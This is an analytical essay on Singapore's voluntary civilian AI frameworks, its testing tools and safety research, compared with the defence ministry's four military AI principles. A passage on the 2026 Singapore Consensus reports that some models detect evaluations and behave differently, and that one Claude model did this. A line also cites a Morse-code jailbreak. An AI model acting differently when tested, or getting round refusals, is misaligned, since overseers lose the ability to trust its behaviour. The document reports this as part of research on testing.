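# Singapore's civilian AI governance and its links to the country's military AI positions

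## Singapore's civilian AI frameworks, testing tools and national strategy

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). For civilian uses, the government relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, testing software and a national strategy, alongside ordinary laws on matters such as personal data, employment and online harm. Military AI comes under the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), which since 2021 has had its own principles requiring military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Officials present civilian and military governance as parts of one national approach. How far that is true depends on whether they share rules, people, tests and research, or only use similar language.

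The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) leads civilian AI governance. Its agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), writes most of the guidance and also serves as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator. MINDEF sets the principles for AI in the Singapore Armed Forces. In *Governing AI* (2025), an ETHOS article for civil servants, MDDI and IMDA ask other agencies to apply the civilian frameworks in their own fields. The article gives finance and health as examples of sectors that already have such guidance, and does not mention MINDEF.

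### The Model Framework

The oldest of the civilian instruments is the Model AI Governance Framework, or Model Framework. PDPC adapted it from a June 2018 discussion paper and launched it at Davos in January 2019. The purpose was partly commercial. Officials hoped that common definitions and principles would give companies more certainty and so encourage them to adopt AI (PDPC, *Model AI Governance Framework*, 2019). PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the second edition, added company examples and advice on robustness, reproducibility and auditability. IMDA still treats the second edition as the base for its later frameworks.

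Two principles underlie it. Organisations should make AI-assisted decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's interests, including their safety, come first. The commission concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability or fairness. It also says that it did not try to write new ethical principles, since it turned existing ones into workplace practices. This complicates any comparison with MINDEF, because the commission and the ministry may use the same word only because each took it from the same international sources.

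The practical advice falls into four areas:

- internal governance, such as who approves a system and who answers for it;
- the level of human involvement in decisions;
- operations, which covers data and the building and upkeep of models;
- communication with customers and other people whom the system affects.

The most distinctive method is in the second area, where an organisation first states what it wants from the AI and weighs that against the risks. It then places the decision on a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to the person or organisation that the decision concerns. It uses this assessment to choose among three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human *over* the loop, a person supervises and can take control when something goes wrong. With the human *out* of the loop, the system decides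 alone and nobody can override it.

PDPC gives the example of an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can let the system make recommendations without human oversight.

A harder case is a bank that wants to use a model to screen loan applications, perhaps to make decisions faster and more consistent. The model could refuse a creditworthy applicant or approve a loan to someone who cannot repay it. The severity of harm is high for a mortgage and lower for a small credit line. The bank has to test the model to estimate the probability of harm. If the model wrongly refused 2 per cent of 10,000 creditworthy applicants, 200 people would be affected, and the errors might cluster in groups poorly represented in the training data. PDPC also suggests, in a footnote, that organisations consider whether harm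 is reversible and whether human review is feasible. Both considerations favour review here, because a refused buyer may lose the house before an appeal succeeds, and a loan officer has time to read a file. The bank could reasonably let the model approve small loans under supervision and have an officer decide every mortgage refusal.

PDPC attaches no fixed level of oversight to any part of the matrix. DBS Bank considered the matrix for a model that detects money laundering and chose a human-over-the-loop approach, Computer Weekly reported. Another bank could use the same matrix and choose looser oversight. Banks must also take account of the financial regulator's own guidance, which adopting the Model Framework does not satisfy.

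Parts of the method would carry over to the armed forces. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely where human control is impossible. It accepts that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in high-speed trading, and air defence involves similar time pressure. But the matrix treats harm as a mistake to keep rare and small. Weapons are used to cause harm deliberately, and the matrix offers no way to distinguish lawful harm from unlawful harm.

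### The generative and agentic versions

In 2024 the government issued a separate version for generative AI. According to ETHOS's summary, it has nine dimensions, the first of which is accountability. Several of the others extend beyond the organisation deploying a system, including incident reporting, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), outside testing, and research on safety and alignment. The 2020 edition mostly covered what a company should do internally.

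Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced the version for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction, so it can cause harm through actions such as making a payment or deleting a database, as well as through bad advice. IMDA released the latest revision, version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

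The framework still assesses risk by probability and severity, but in more detail. Severity now depends on how much error is tolerable in the field, what data the agent can reach, and whether it can change records or only read them. Probability rises with the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of the task. Reversibility, a footnote in 2020, is now one of the main factors.

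IMDA is firmer than before that people must remain answerable for what agents do, but it also acknowledges more openly that continuous oversight of every agent "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends requiring human approval at chosen checkpoints, above all before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and agreeing in advance how the deploying organisation and its suppliers divide responsibility. IMDA is also concerned about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because it is usually right, so it advises organisations to audit their human reviewers as well as the software. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, since someone who approves everything within seconds is probably not reviewing carefully.

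For example, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its AI agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes.

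### How AI Verify works

The frameworks advise organisations on what to do, and IMDA's AI Verify toolkit helps them check whether they have done it. The International Science Council (2026) describes the toolkit as a practical way to validate AI systems against governance principles. The eleven principles include transparency, explainability and reproducibility.

A test consists of process checks and technical tests. In the process checks, staff record what they have done about each principle, such as who approved the system or what users learn about it, and provide documents as evidence. The technical tests run software against the model and its test data to measure properties such as fairness and robustness. Only process checks can assess some principles, because software cannot measure, for example, whether a company has a proper complaints channel. The toolkit combines both sets of results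 in a report that the organisation can show to managers, customers or a regulator.

Such a report covers one system and only the tests that its owner ran. It is not a licence, and it does not prove that the system is safe or complies with the law. Later changes to the model or its data can make the results out of date. In ETHOS, officials call AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool". When a member of Parliament asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, MDDI replied in February 2026 that testing standards were still developing. It pointed to AI Verify as practical support but announced no audits.

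The tool initially covered conventional machine learning. According to the Government of Singapore's May 2026 update to the national strategy, it now also covers the risks of generative AI, and a companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models with benchmarks and simulated attacks. The AI Verify Foundation, which the government launched in 2023 to involve outside developers, has more than 250 corporate members. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox lets independent firms test applications for the companies that deploy them, and by May it had handled 30 applications in 14 sectors. The Legal 500, a legal directory, reported a plan to accredit testing companies by the third quarter of 2026.

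AI Verify is open source. A defence agency could run it without involving IMDA, and outsiders would not necessarily learn of it.

### The national strategy and its silence on defence

The national plan is the obvious place to look for a link between Singapore's civilian and military AI governance. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) sets out ten "enablers" and fifteen actions for the following three to five years. OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists the ministry in charge as the Ministry of Communications and Information, now MDDI.

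One of the strategy's enablers is a "trusted environment", in which people can use AI confident that their interests are protected. The government promises a mixture of regulation and voluntary guidelines. Under Action 13, it will keep the Model Framework and AI Verify up to date and fit its interventions to the risks of each sector. In the strategy's example, an AI feature in a video game needs less care than one that helps managers choose whom to hire. Action 14 aims to raise security for "all system owners using AI". Taken literally, this would include the armed forces, but the measures listed are toolkits for enterprises and individuals, and technical guidelines drawn up with the private sector.

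The strategy does not discuss defence, and its vision, enablers and actions do not mention MINDEF, the armed forces or military uses of AI. The closest it comes is a passage on diplomacy that urges countries to "avoid AI creating strategic risks and instability". The Government of Singapore's May 2026 update also omits defence, which is more noticeable there because the chapter on government covers the police and the Ministry of Home Affairs. The update singles out healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure for tailored safeguards.

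Coordination between agencies remains a possible channel. Action 13 also provides for a common platform where regulatory agencies can coordinate on AI, and ETHOS mentions an AI Governance Roundtable for public agencies. MINDEF may well take part, but neither document lists the members.

### Who the instruments are for

| Instrument | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Model Framework (2020) | Organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale | Voluntary |
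| Generative AI version (2024) | Anyone deploying generative AI | Guidelines |
| Agentic AI version 1.5 (2026) | Organisations deploying agents, whether they build or buy them | Guidance |
| AI Verify | Organisations that want to test their own systems | Optional tool |
| National AI Strategy 2.0 (2023) | Government, with plans for industry and research | Policy, not law |

None of these descriptions of the intended audience names or excludes the armed forces. PDPC calls the Model Framework "sector-agnostic" and defines organisations as "companies or other entities" that use AI in their operations. It also offers to work with public agencies that want to adapt the text. MINDEF could accept that offer or use the matrix independently, but the broad wording is not evidence that it did either. Because the framework is voluntary, it would not bind MINDEF.

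### Pressure for binding rules

Officials defend the voluntary approach in ETHOS, arguing that laws passed too early may prove ineffective and that existing laws already cover many of the harms. For example, an employer is responsible for biased treatment of staff whether or not software caused it. But guidance alone gives an injured person little to enforce, and through 2026 members of Parliament pressed the ministry on when it would go beyond guidance.

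Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied on 6 May 2026 that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would keep watching how sectors used agents, but it did not say what would lead to enforceable standards. On liability for harm from language models, MDDI said on 7 May 2026 that courts can apply existing tort and contract law, though it was still studying whether gaps remained.

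The fullest statement was MDDI's reply to Alex Yeo on 7 July 2026. Yeo had asked which risk factors would justify regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. MDDI listed three considerations: how an organisation deploys the technology, what kind of harm may follow, and whether existing measures address that harm. It added that sector guidelines may start as non-binding and inform later policy. It did not commit to mandatory human oversight. Its examples were all civilian, from elections and scams to banking and health.

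In August, MDDI was asked about the standard of care for companies that deploy autonomous agents, and whether AI Verify would extend to such systems. MDDI (2026) restated the principle of human and organisational accountability and referred to its July reply on tighter requirements, but did not answer the question about AI Verify. In September, when Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for chatbots in sensitive uses, MDDI (2026) cited the same considerations as in July.

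Ministers put somewhat more emphasis on safeguards in the autumn. Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). By 6 October she was talking of stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, which the government was studying (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). A day later her colleague Tan Kiat How said that the government was strengthening its frameworks for agentic AI (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, described work with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

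## The Ministry of Defence's four AI principles compared with the civilian frameworks

Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, announced MINDEF's AI principles in October 2021. They are far shorter than any of the civilian frameworks. The fullest public explanation runs to four short paragraphs, which Singapore has submitted to the United Nations twice, in 2024 and 2025, in nearly the same words. The 2025 version, the Government of Singapore's *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, pairs each principle with a risk:

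- *Responsible* concerns emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developers did not plan. Each system needs a well-defined intended use, and both developers and users are responsible for the outcomes.
- *Reliable* concerns errors in a system's output. The amount of testing should suit the intended use, and designers should minimise unintended bias and aim for consistent results.
- *Robust* concerns malicious actors who exploit the AI. Designers should plan for cyberattacks and for inputs made to fool the system, and developers should document their work to support explainability.
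- *Safe* concerns failure in safety-critical settings. A system should be safe for the vehicle or other platform that carries it, and for the equipment and personnel nearby.

One fault can violate several of these principles. Baharudin reports in *SAF looking to AI to reduce training risks, says Ng Eng Hen* that the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) are exploring AI that would identify risks in real time as soldiers train. If such a system overlooked a soldier in the line of fire, the missed detection would be a reliability failure, and the danger to the soldier would be a safety failure.

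### Where the principles came from

The dates do not fit well with officials' current presentation of the principles as the defence part of a national policy. Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, announced them at a defence technology summit, in a passage about international cooperation. He first praised the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group, then mentioned the second edition of the Model Framework and the foreign expert groups whose feedback had gone into it. In the next sentence he said that Singapore had established "preliminary AI guiding principles" for its defence establishment. He offered the Model Framework and the principles as examples of Singapore's work, and did not say that MINDEF had derived its principles from the Model Framework.

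National AI Strategy 2.0 dates from December 2023, so it cannot have prompted the 2021 defence principles, but Ng (2024) presented them as following from it. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, he told other governments that under the strategy "various sectors must develop detailed frameworks" for AI governance, and that "accordingly" the defence sector had had principles since 2021. Singapore did have an earlier AI strategy, from 2019 (Harjani, 2025), but Ng did not cite it in either his 2021 or his 2024 speech.

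The 2025 UN submission is easier to reconcile with the dates. The government describes defence there as one of several sectors "developing frameworks" to support the strategy's aim of a trusted environment. The government may have brought the older principles under the newer strategy later.

Singapore's May 2024 paper on autonomous weapons, published in a United Nations compilation of states' views, describes several years of talks on the defence principles with military planners, defence engineers, international lawyers and "policy professionals". If the talks began several years before October 2021, they started in about 2018 or 2019, when the privacy regulator was preparing the first Model Framework. Gal's (2019) commentary on AI ethics in *Singapore Defence Technology Summit* suggests that the topic was also being discussed around the defence technology summit by then. The civilian and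 defence texts may therefore have developed side by side. The "policy professionals" may have included people from the civilian agencies, but there is no public list of participants or published draft to settle this.

The wording could also have come from the United States. The US Department of Defense's first AI strategy called for "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure" systems, according to RSIS (2020), a Singapore school of international studies, and in early 2020 the department adopted principles that begin with "responsible". The legal scholar Liivoja (2025) finds in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* that Singapore's terminology mirrors that of the American, British and NATO principles, though with a narrower focus on managing risk. NATO adopted its principles ten days after Ng's speech and Britain published its own in 2022,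 so only the American principles were public early enough to be a model. Shared vocabulary is still weak evidence of borrowing, as it is between MINDEF and the Model Framework.

Michael Raska, in RSIS's *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024), is more confident about a civilian origin. He writes that the values in National AI Strategy 2.0 shape how Singapore brings AI into its military, and cites the four principles in support. He infers this influence from the resemblance between the two texts, but the principles predate the strategy. The public record supports only the narrower claim that the government now places the defence principles under its national strategy. It remains unknown whether civilian policy influenced their content in 2021.

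### Point by point

| Point | Four defence principles | Civilian frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and users are both responsible for outcomes | Clear roles inside the organisation; for agents, an agreed division with suppliers |
| Testing | To a level that suits the intended use | Scaled to risk, with AI Verify as an optional tool |
| Bias | Part of reliability | Part of fairness |
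| Documentation and explainability | Document development to support explainability | Explain decisions and be ready for an audit |
| Adversarial threats | Central to one of the four principles | Part of wider advice on robustness |
| Human involvement | No stated requirement | Risk matrix; human approval at checkpoints |
| Affected people | Safety of nearby personnel | Communication with customers and others affected |
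| Outside scrutiny | No stated requirement | Voluntary self-assessment and outside testing |

The civilian and military principles are closest on testing. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a one-page summary from the privacy regulator, PDPC, recommends a "risk-based approach" to measures such as robustness and regular tuning, much as MINDEF does. MINDEF's principle is harder to act on because its sentence on testing does not specify who must do the testing or decide that it is enough. Companies can at least start with AI Verify, while defence engineers were still developing methods for checking autonomous systems in March 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025).

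The civilian frameworks are concerned with bias mainly because it can lead to unfair treatment, as with the bank's loan model, while MINDEF treats it as a source of wrong answers. Liivoja finds bias placed this way only in Singapore's set of principles. For example, a vehicle detector trained mostly on pictures of deserts might miss vehicles under trees. It would be biased in MINDEF's sense, even though it had not treated anyone unfairly.

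Explainability also serves different people. The second edition of the Model Framework defines auditability as a system's readiness for an assessment of its "algorithms, data and design processes", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The good development records MINDEF wants would help prepare a system for such an assessment, but they would be much more useful to an engineer or an investigator than to an officer who needs to know within a minute why the software recommends one plan over another. The civilian framework also calls for organisations to explain decisions to the people affected.

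MINDEF puts more weight on deliberate attack than the civilian frameworks do. That is to be expected, since a bank may face fraudsters but an army has to assume that a capable state is trying to deceive its systems.

The largest gap in the Ministry of Defence's four principles is human involvement. The American and NATO principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" by people, and the British principles call for defined means of human control. The American and NATO principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The ministry's principles contain neither requirement, but PDPC advises organisations to provide for human takeover or safe shutdown in safety-critical systems.

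Singapore has partly filled this gap through diplomacy. In 2024 it endorsed a non-binding international text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, which includes commitments to "appropriate human involvement" and measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Ng described the text as "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint" (MINDEF, *Dr Ng*, 2024). But nobody has defined "appropriate". Liivoja thinks such phrases raise as many questions as they answer, and suspects that no more practical wording could hold for every kind of AI system. That is a fair defence of MINDEF's silence at the level of principle, but it makes rules for particular kinds of system more important.

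Duties to affected people differ partly because an army, unlike a business, cannot notify everyone its operations may harm or take their complaints beforehand. Civilians' main protection in war is international humanitarian law, which Singapore accepts as applying to military AI. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) notes that the country acceded to the Geneva Conventions in 1973 and that the SAF trains in the law. The ministry's list of treaties does not include Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with detailed rules on precautions in attack, though many of those rules also bind states that have not joined it.

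The principles go further than the law of armed conflict in some respects. Liivoja points out that a system prone to causing friendly fire would not breach that law for that reason alone. It would, however, fail to meet MINDEF's principles of reliability and safety. Singapore's 2024 paper lists friendly fire as a risk, along with unintended escalation and unlawful harm to civilians.

Outside scrutiny of civilian AI is voluntary and often limited, but independent firms can test applications. The government has also published a self-assessment guide that, according to PDPC, helps organisations find gaps in their governance. The defence principles have no comparable guide.

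### A planning aid under both sets

According to RSIS's *Military AI Governance* (2024), armed forces will probably use decision-support software more widely than autonomous weapons, although public debate concentrates on the weapons. For example, a brigade headquarters could use an AI planning aid to rank routes for a supply convoy based on drone and patrol reports.

A staff officer applying the civilian method would first consider the possible harm. A bad route could get soldiers killed, which is irreversible, so an officer should approve every route. The brigade would let the aid read maps and reports but not issue orders. The brigade would also track how often officers overruled the aid and how quickly they decided, so that approval did not become a formality.

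The defence principles partly overlap with the civilian frameworks. For example, a brigade using an AI aid to rank supply routes would define that as its purpose, and engineers would test the aid for that purpose and document how they built it. They would also have to consider an enemy who plants false reports to draw a convoy into an ambush. A company following the 2020 Model Framework could easily give less thought to such deliberate deception.

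Then, during a battle, an officer asks the aid to rank enemy positions for shelling. The aid can do this because it works from the same reports. MINDEF's principles imply that the officer has gone beyond the intended use, but the published text does not specify who may approve a new use or whether engineers must test the aid again first.

If the aid misreads one report in fifty, the brigade might accept that for supply routes, provided a patrol checks the road ahead. For shelling, a single misread report could put a school on the target list. The "reliable" principle requires different levels of testing for these two uses, but MINDEF has not published the levels or named who sets them. If shells hit the school, the developer and the user are both responsible, but there is no published rule for dividing that responsibility or choosing who investigates.

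The civilian frameworks would not settle the matter either, since they were not written for decisions about lawful targets. MINDEF may well have internal orders that answer all these questions, but outsiders cannot check.

### Officials on human accountability in 2026

Ministers and officials are now more explicit about human control than the four principles are. Answering questions at a public forum on 24 June 2026, Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing said that AI can speed up reading information, identifying targets and choosing weapons, but that people must remain part of every military operation. He also warned against handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands, according to Tamil Murasu (2026), Singapore's Tamil-language daily.

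This goes further than the 2021 text but leaves the human's role open. A person who approves each strike is part of the operation, and so is one who sets the mission and then watches a screen. Chan's remark therefore fits both what the Model Framework calls a human in the loop and what it calls a human over the loop.

A month later, the ministry's top civil servant discussed agentic AI in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (Leong, 2026). He told a symposium of defence officials that military agents may have access to sensitive data and be able to take highly consequential actions, "including lethal tasks". He said that machines "cannot carry responsibility" and that people and institutions must. He also said that senior officials and commanders could not leave the problem to IT teams.

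Leong presented accountability as a question that defence professionals still have to answer, and he announced no rules for AI agents. He also did not mention IMDA's framework for agentic AI, which was then six months old. Version 1.5 of that framework already had advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). All three would matter to a headquarters that used agents. Leong looked instead to international bodies on military AI and cybersecurity.

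Civilian ministers use much the same language. In May 2026 the foreign minister told an audience of AI engineers that "you cannot delegate accountability" (Balakrishnan (2026), in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*). In September Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The government evidently has a common position. IMDA has turned it into checkpoints and advice on auditing reviewers, but MINDEF has published nothing equivalent.

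Time pressure makes human oversight difficult. In *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, Balakrishnan (2025) told the UN Security Council that in today's wars human fingers "are often not on the triggers", because forces face so many targets at once. Chan expects future SAF commanders to lead smaller units and carry greater responsibilities as warfare becomes more decentralised, according to AsiaOne's *SAF commanders must shoulder greater responsibilities as warfare evolves* (2026). If those responsibilities include answering for what AI recommends, the burden may fall on fairly junior people with little time to question it.

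### Should MINDEF publish more?

As of late 2026, no public document appears to turn the four principles into detailed rules. When Ng spoke in 2024 of "detailed frameworks" for each sector, he listed only four broad areas for defence. In *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025), Ng named the principles again without adding to them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' web page, *Disarmament*, repeats the four paragraphs from the UN submissions and does not point to anything more specific. Leong promised written guidelines in July 2026, but they were for putting UN cyber norms into practice across Southeast Asian defence forces.

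There are good reasons for some secrecy. An enemy who knew which decoys had fooled the planning aid in testing would build more of them, and one who knew when the software refers a decision to a human could try to flood the headquarters with such cases. Ng said in 2024 that all countries will want to use AI "to gain an edge over their adversaries", and a small state has particular reason to protect any edge it has. The law also does not clearly require openness. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons for legality, but Russia argued in the same 2024 United Nations compilation that the protocol does not oblige them to publish the results.

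These reasons apply mostly to test results, thresholds and technical details, and much less to procedure. Britain, which also has adversaries, has published its directive on defence AI, JSP 936. Liivoja reports that it requires staff to identify everyone a system may affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on each group. Publication gives Parliament and the public a standard to hold British staff to, though it does not guarantee that staff follow the directive.

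Singapore has its own reasons to do the same. It conscripts young men, so many families have a direct interest in how the SAF tests the AI systems their sons work with. It has also urged other states at the Security Council to share experiences and best practices, and that request would be more persuasive if Singapore had published more of its own. MINDEF could publish who approves a new use of a system, when engineers must retest it and who investigates a failure, without revealing how well any particular system works.

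## Safety research and testing on the civilian and defence sides

MINDEF and the civilian agencies both call for AI testing that suits the intended use, and both need skilled testers to do it. On the civilian side, much of that expertise is in the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), the public body for AI safety research and testing. The armed forces rely on the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which buys and builds their systems, and DSO National Laboratories (DSO), which does defence research. Shared methods or testers would be better evidence of a common approach than similar wording.

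### The AI Safety Institute

On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). IMDA sets policy, deals with foreign governments and shares the technical work with the centre (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *About Us*). The centre has had a $50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation since October 2022. The grant predates the institute and also pays for work on data sharing and for training 100 researchers, so it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety.

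The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists four initial areas of interest: testing, safe model design, content assurance, and governance. The institute now also studies social effects such as emotional dependency on AI. Its testing concentrates on agents and on languages other than English, because a model that behaves well in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. In 2024 it was in talks with its American and British counterparts, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. The joint tests it now lists are these:

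- With an international network of similar institutes, it tested agents in several languages, using the Moonshot software that accompanies AI Verify.
- With Japan's institute, it translated local safety benchmarks into other languages.
- With Canada's, it examined whether language models that grade other models' answers mark consistently from one language to another. A grader that is lenient in Tamil would make a model look safer in Tamil than it is.
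- With South Korea's, it studied whether agents leak data while carrying out routine tasks.

The institute's overview shows what Singapore thinks is worth testing, but it gives no results for any of these exercises.

The institute's published remit does not mention defence or national security, but it does not rule out military work. The institute says its work should help organisations, policymakers and researchers, and it lists foreign institutes and countries in the region as partners.

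IMDA and MDDI have made the newest announcements on testing. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to work together on frontier AI safety (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) links the agreement to concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026).

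IMDA announced three further measures the same day: a guide to testing agents, an accreditation scheme for testing firms and a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Under the guide, organisations identify an agent's risks, design tests for them, and check which tools the agent uses, what data it accesses and what it decides (Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). This partly answers the question about testing agents that MDDI had left open in August.

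### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also brings foreign researchers together to agree on which safety problems most need work. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025, and the meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for general-purpose AI.

A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, prepared the first draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies and public institutes. The participants then commented in several rounds, in writing and in person. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA. The contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not commit any government or company.

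The contributors sort the research into three areas. *Risk assessment* means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. One goal is to protect both parties during testing, so that the evaluator cannot see the model's inner parameters and the developer cannot find out which tests the evaluator ran. *Development* covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and check the result. *Control* covers what happens after release, including monitoring, off-switches and ways for a person to override the system.

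One proposal on control is directly relevant to the gap in MINDEF's principles. The contributors want researchers to find a way to measure how far a system is under the "meaningful control" of its human operators. Such a measure would help define the "appropriate human involvement" that Singapore endorsed in 2024.

The *Consensus* also argues that rivals should cooperate on safety. Companies and countries compete over what AI can do, but some safety knowledge gives its owner hardly any advantage, and an accident hurts everyone, including the competitors of whoever caused it. Sharing such knowledge is therefore in each party's own interest, which is also why Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The *Consensus* accepts that sharing has limits. A country may want to warn others that a new model could help criminals, yet hesitate to share the techniques that draw out a model's most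 dangerous abilities.

The argument is weaker between armed forces because an army can gain from its rival's failures, whereas Boeing does not gain from a crash. If a navy discovers that a widely used image model misidentifies fishing boats as patrol craft in haze, it has good reason to tell its neighbours, because a mistaken shot could start a conflict. If it discovers instead that a rival's model cannot detect the navy's ships in haze, it will keep quiet. Militaries would most plausibly cooperate on preventing accidents that neither side wants.

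### What changed in 2026

A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and led to a revised edition dated July. The contributors made societal resilience, previously a short part of control, a fourth area. They reasoned that incidents had multiplied despite efforts to prevent them, so societies also had to prepare for failures. They gave more attention to cyberattacks and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimated that these models were three to twelve months behind the best closed models.

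They were also more worried about whether tests can be trusted. Some models now recognise when someone is evaluating them and may behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this so often in one Claude model that it did not consider its own results reliable evidence of alignment. This would be a problem for a military planning aid, because armed forces do much of their testing in exercises, and a model might tell an exercise from a real operation.

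A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping its actions traceable and making sure people can interrupt it. These are close to the advice in IMDA's framework for agentic AI, and IMDA staff helped write both documents.

The revised edition concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to make developers use them. This is a problem for Singapore's voluntary frameworks, which depend on companies wanting to follow them.

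### Weapons and verification in the two editions

Neither the 2025 text nor the main report of 2026 discusses how armed forces should use AI. Both deal with weapons almost entirely as a form of misuse. The 2025 text calls for tests of "dual-use" cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help both a medical researcher and a poisoner. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The 2026 report warns that a major biological attack with AI's help might be possible within months or years, and urges governments to prepare for terrorism. Neither considers whether a government should use the same model in both a hospital and a military headquarters.

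The 2026 contributors come closest to discussing warfare in a sentence about drones. They recommend simulations to give early warning if general-purpose vision models would let many more people use, or misuse, autonomous drones. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reports that DSTA is working with the French AI company Mistral to adapt vision-language models so that drones can navigate by themselves. DSTA is therefore trying to build an ability that the safety researchers would treat as a warning sign. The same simulations could serve both groups, but there is no sign that anyone has proposed sharing them.

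Verification appears both as an engineering check that a system meets its specification and as a way to check compliance with international agreements. For the second use, the contributors think that mechanisms built into computer chips could one day prove who is running what, where and on how much hardware, without exposing company secrets. In principle, states could use such proof to check compliance with a treaty on AI. This would work best for large data centres, because a small model running on a drone would be much harder to monitor. Neither edition proposes using these mechanisms for arms control.

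The project brought together much of Singapore's civilian AI establishment, but nobody on either contributor list gives MINDEF, DSTA or DSO as an affiliation. The 2025 list includes people from IMDA, MDDI, Singapore AISI, the Cyber Security Agency and AI Singapore, the national AI research and talent programme. The 2026 list includes AI Singapore again and the HD Centre, which mediates in armed conflicts. Defence researchers may still have read drafts or talked to colleagues who attended.

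### Testing on the defence side

In March 2025 Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, told a defence technology summit that DSTA was working with industry and academia on "verification and validation frameworks" for autonomous systems, according to GovInsider.

Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the user's needs. For example, the navy might specify that an unmanned patrol boat keep 50 metres from other vessels. Engineers would verify this by running the boat through many encounters and measuring the distance. But if fishing boats in the area trail nets 200 metres long, a patrol boat that passed verification would still foul the nets and so fail validation.

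DSTA does not appear to have published the frameworks or named its academic partners, some of whom could also do civilian safety research. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DSTA started from civilian methods, foreign military standards or its own experience with aircraft and ships.

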